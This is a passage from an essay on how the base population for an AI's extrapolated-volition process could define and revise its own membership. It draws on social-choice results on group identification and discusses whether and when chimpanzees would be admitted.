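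Some groups never settle their membership. Suppose three out of five people vote to admit four newcomers, who turn out not to want to belong. The newcomers and the two people who opposed admitting them then vote, six to three, to remove the newcomers. That leaves the original five, who vote to admit them again. Designers could stop this by banning second invitations, but that rule would come from them rather than from the group.

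### Groups that define themselves

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, without extrapolation. In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a society whose members each list the people they regard as "Js". The Js might be the Sikhs who are to guard certain temples, or the Jews entitled to become citizens under Israel's Law of Return. A rule turns these lists into one official list, and Kasher and Rubinstein ask which rules satisfy various requirements, or *axioms*.

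Under the *liberal rule*, a person is a J exactly when she lists herself. They prove that it is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms:

- *Consensus:* someone whom everybody lists is in, and someone whom nobody lists is out.
- *Symmetry:* two people who stand in the same position in everybody's lists get the same answer.
- *Monotonicity:* someone who is in stays in if one more person lists her, and someone who is out stays out if one person stops listing her.
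- *Independence:* a person's membership depends only on who lists her and on which other people are members.
- *The liberal principle:* if anyone lists herself, the official list cannot be empty, and if anyone leaves herself off, it cannot include everybody.

Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, later showed that three of the five axioms are enough. The liberal principle applies only when the official list would contain nobody or everybody, but the proof needs it. Without it, a rule that admits only the people whom everyone lists would satisfy the other four axioms. So the proof singles out self-definition only under the assumption that a person's view of herself has some special importance.

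A different set of assumptions leads to dictatorship. Suppose every person's list of Js includes someone and leaves someone out, and the official list must do the same. Suppose also that each person's membership depends only on who lists *her*. Kasher and Rubinstein show that the only rules that also satisfy consensus always make the same person's list official. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*.

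Majority voting fails because it can admit everyone even when all the voters agree that somebody should be left out. If person 1 lists 1 and 2, person 2 lists 1 and 3, and person 3 lists 2 and 3, each of them gets two votes and is admitted. CEV's designers can avoid this problem because they don't have to require that anyone be excluded.

Kasher and Rubinstein also consider rules that sort a whole society into groups. If a rule must put two people together whenever everyone in the society does, and its decision must depend only on opinions about those two, it has to be an *oligarchy*. In an oligarchy, two people are grouped together exactly when every member of a fixed subset of the society thinks they belong together. Kasher and Rubinstein call their work a purely logical exercise and do not recommend dictators. Someone who dislikes one of these conclusions can use the proof to find the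 axiom she rejects.

Samet and Schmeidler's *Between Liberalism and Democracy* describes a family of rules that differ in how much weight they give a person's own view of whether she belongs to the group. The rules range from letting her decide alone to letting a majority decide.

Miller's *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification* gives another argument for self-definition, about questions with more than one part. Suppose three members of a base of "living humans" consider a human mind running on a computer. Anna thinks it is human and alive, Bob thinks it is human but not alive, and Carol thinks it is alive but not human. If they vote on the two parts separately, majorities call it human and alive, so it is admitted. If they vote once on whether it is a living human, only Anna says yes. Miller shows that, apart from trivial rules and rules that favour particular voters, only the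 liberal rule always avoids such conflicts. Cho and Ju (2020), in *Group identification*, find that the liberal rule is the only "democratic" one among the rules that meet their requirement of independence between groups.

Self-definition would work badly for CEV. A chimpanzee cannot put itself on a list, and anyone with enough computers could build a billion digital minds that all listed themselves.

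### Two ways to start a growing group

The philosopher Asa Kasher had earlier proposed a procedure that resembles self-revision more closely. It starts with the people everyone lists, adds anyone one of them lists, then adds anyone a new member lists, until nobody is left to add. *Procedural Group Identification* (Dimitrov, Sung and Xu 2006) compares this with a version that starts with everyone who lists herself and grows in the same way.

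In their example, person 1 lists 1 and 2 as members, person 2 lists 2 and 3, and person 3 lists only 2. Kasher's procedure begins with person 2, whom everyone lists. Person 2 brings in person 3, who adds nobody new, so the group ends as 2 and 3. The other version begins with everyone who lists himself, which means 1 and 2. Person 2 again brings in person 3, so the group includes all three. Both versions use the same lists and the same rule for adding people, and differ only in the starting group.

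Dimitrov and his co-authors trace the difference to the axioms. Both procedures satisfy consensus, and both treat the views of insiders equally. Kasher's procedure ignores an outsider's opinion about anyone, including himself, unless it completes a unanimous vote. The version that starts with self-definition lets an outsider in as soon as he claims membership. (To pick out this version, they also need an axiom under which people who list more names never cause a member to lose her place.)

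A designer therefore has to decide whether a person's own claim should count before any insider has accepted it. Kasher and Rubinstein thought it hard to justify starting with the people everyone lists rather than some other set. They also report that Kasher left out the liberal principle because he wanted to rely on fairness alone. Fairness may call for self-determination in a political group, but people do not become members of a profession just by saying they are.

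Both procedures draw the founders from the members' own lists, which is an advantage over having the designers name them. But the theorist still has to say who may submit a list. If someone adds a chimpanzee to the society and it submits an empty list, no person is on everyone's list. Kasher's procedure then has nobody to start with, so the group has no members.

Both procedures also require only one insider's support for admission. Under that rule, the three open people among the ten contributors could have expanded the base to all 120 people against the wishes of the other seven.

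### Conditions for the defenders' reply

When a critic wants chimpanzees in the base, defenders reply that extrapolated people will admit them if that is right. Whether this is a good answer depends on five conditions, each with an empirical part and a moral part.

| Condition | What someone would have to find out | What someone would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable starting bases reach the same end | Where each base would end up | Which bases are reasonable |
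| Exclusion rests on errors that knowledge or argument would remove | Why members refuse | Whether a refusal can be wrong when it rests on no factual error |
| The excluded can join before irreversible harm | How long revision takes, and what happens meanwhile | Which harms later membership cannot make good |
| Enough members agree to meet the threshold for change | How many would agree | How many should have to |
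| Members' care does the work of standing | Whether members would understand and protect outsiders' interests | Whether protection without a say is enough |

Defenders do not always need all five. If the chimpanzees will be admitted to the group, members' care only has to protect them until then. If that care would protect them permanently, and protection is all they are owed, it matters much less whether they are ever admitted.

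In the illustration, designers who start with at least 81 of the 100 people need not worry about which ones they have missed, but they do need to worry if they start with ten. Most people would agree with a defender who says that ten contributors are not a reasonable base. But if her only evidence that 120 is the right result is that reasonable bases lead there, she cannot call this base unreasonable just because it stays at ten. She needs a separate reason, such as fairness to the other 90 people. Starting with a narrow base may also be wrong even if it would reach the right result, as Moret's example of extrapolating only men suggests.

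The condition about errors decides which of the two groups of contributors the designers get. Suppose eight of the ten contributors would refuse to admit anyone today. If four of them refuse only because they wrongly believe that chimpanzees feel no pain, six of the ten will be open to new members once those four learn the truth, and the base will grow to 120. If only one refuses for that reason, seven will still refuse and the base will stay at ten. Those seven may know exactly what a chimpanzee feels and not care. Psychologists could help designers estimate how many people are like that, but they could not show that those people are mistaken.

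Admission can also come too late. If each round of revision carries a 5 per cent chance that something irreversible happens to the chimpanzees, and they need ten rounds to get in, the chance that it happens before they are admitted is about 40 per cent. Yudkowsky's one piece of advice for humanity after superintelligence arrives is to take things slowly. This would help if people were slow to use their new power but did not slow the revision itself. Designers could also have the machine settle the group's membership inside its models before acting in the world, which would remove many of the dangers.

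What counts as irreversible is partly a moral question. Extinction plainly counts, but later membership also cannot undo pain that an animal has already felt. Someone who counts all serious suffering as irreversible will want the chimpanzees protected from the first day, and an assurance that they will be admitted later will matter much less to her.

The threshold for change can matter as much as anyone's opinions. If admission needs two thirds of the members instead of a majority, the 60 open people out of 100 are too few to admit the chimpanzees, and the six open contributors out of ten are too few to admit even the other 90 people. A lower threshold would fix this but make it easier to admit crowds of allies, so designers would have to judge which mistake is worse.

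Goodin's discussion of guardians helps to show when care can replace standing. Future people and young children cannot vote, so others have to look after their interests. A guardian needs enough knowledge to see what is good for the person in her care, and enough will to act on it when it conflicts with her own interests. Goodin thinks guardianship works tolerably well when we can find people close enough to the one they represent. Extrapolation should greatly improve a guardian's knowledge of chimpanzees, but it will not necessarily make her more willing to act in their interests.

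Designers could give each chimpanzee a human guardian with a separate vote to cast on its behalf. Unlike Arbital's plan, this would not require animal lovers to use their own influence. Somebody would still have to appoint the guardians and decide what they should aim for. In the illustration, 20 guardians would raise the vote for admission from 60 out of 100 to 80 out of 120, which is exactly two thirds. The chimpanzees would be admitted under a two-thirds rule that would otherwise have excluded them, even though none of the 100 people had changed their minds.
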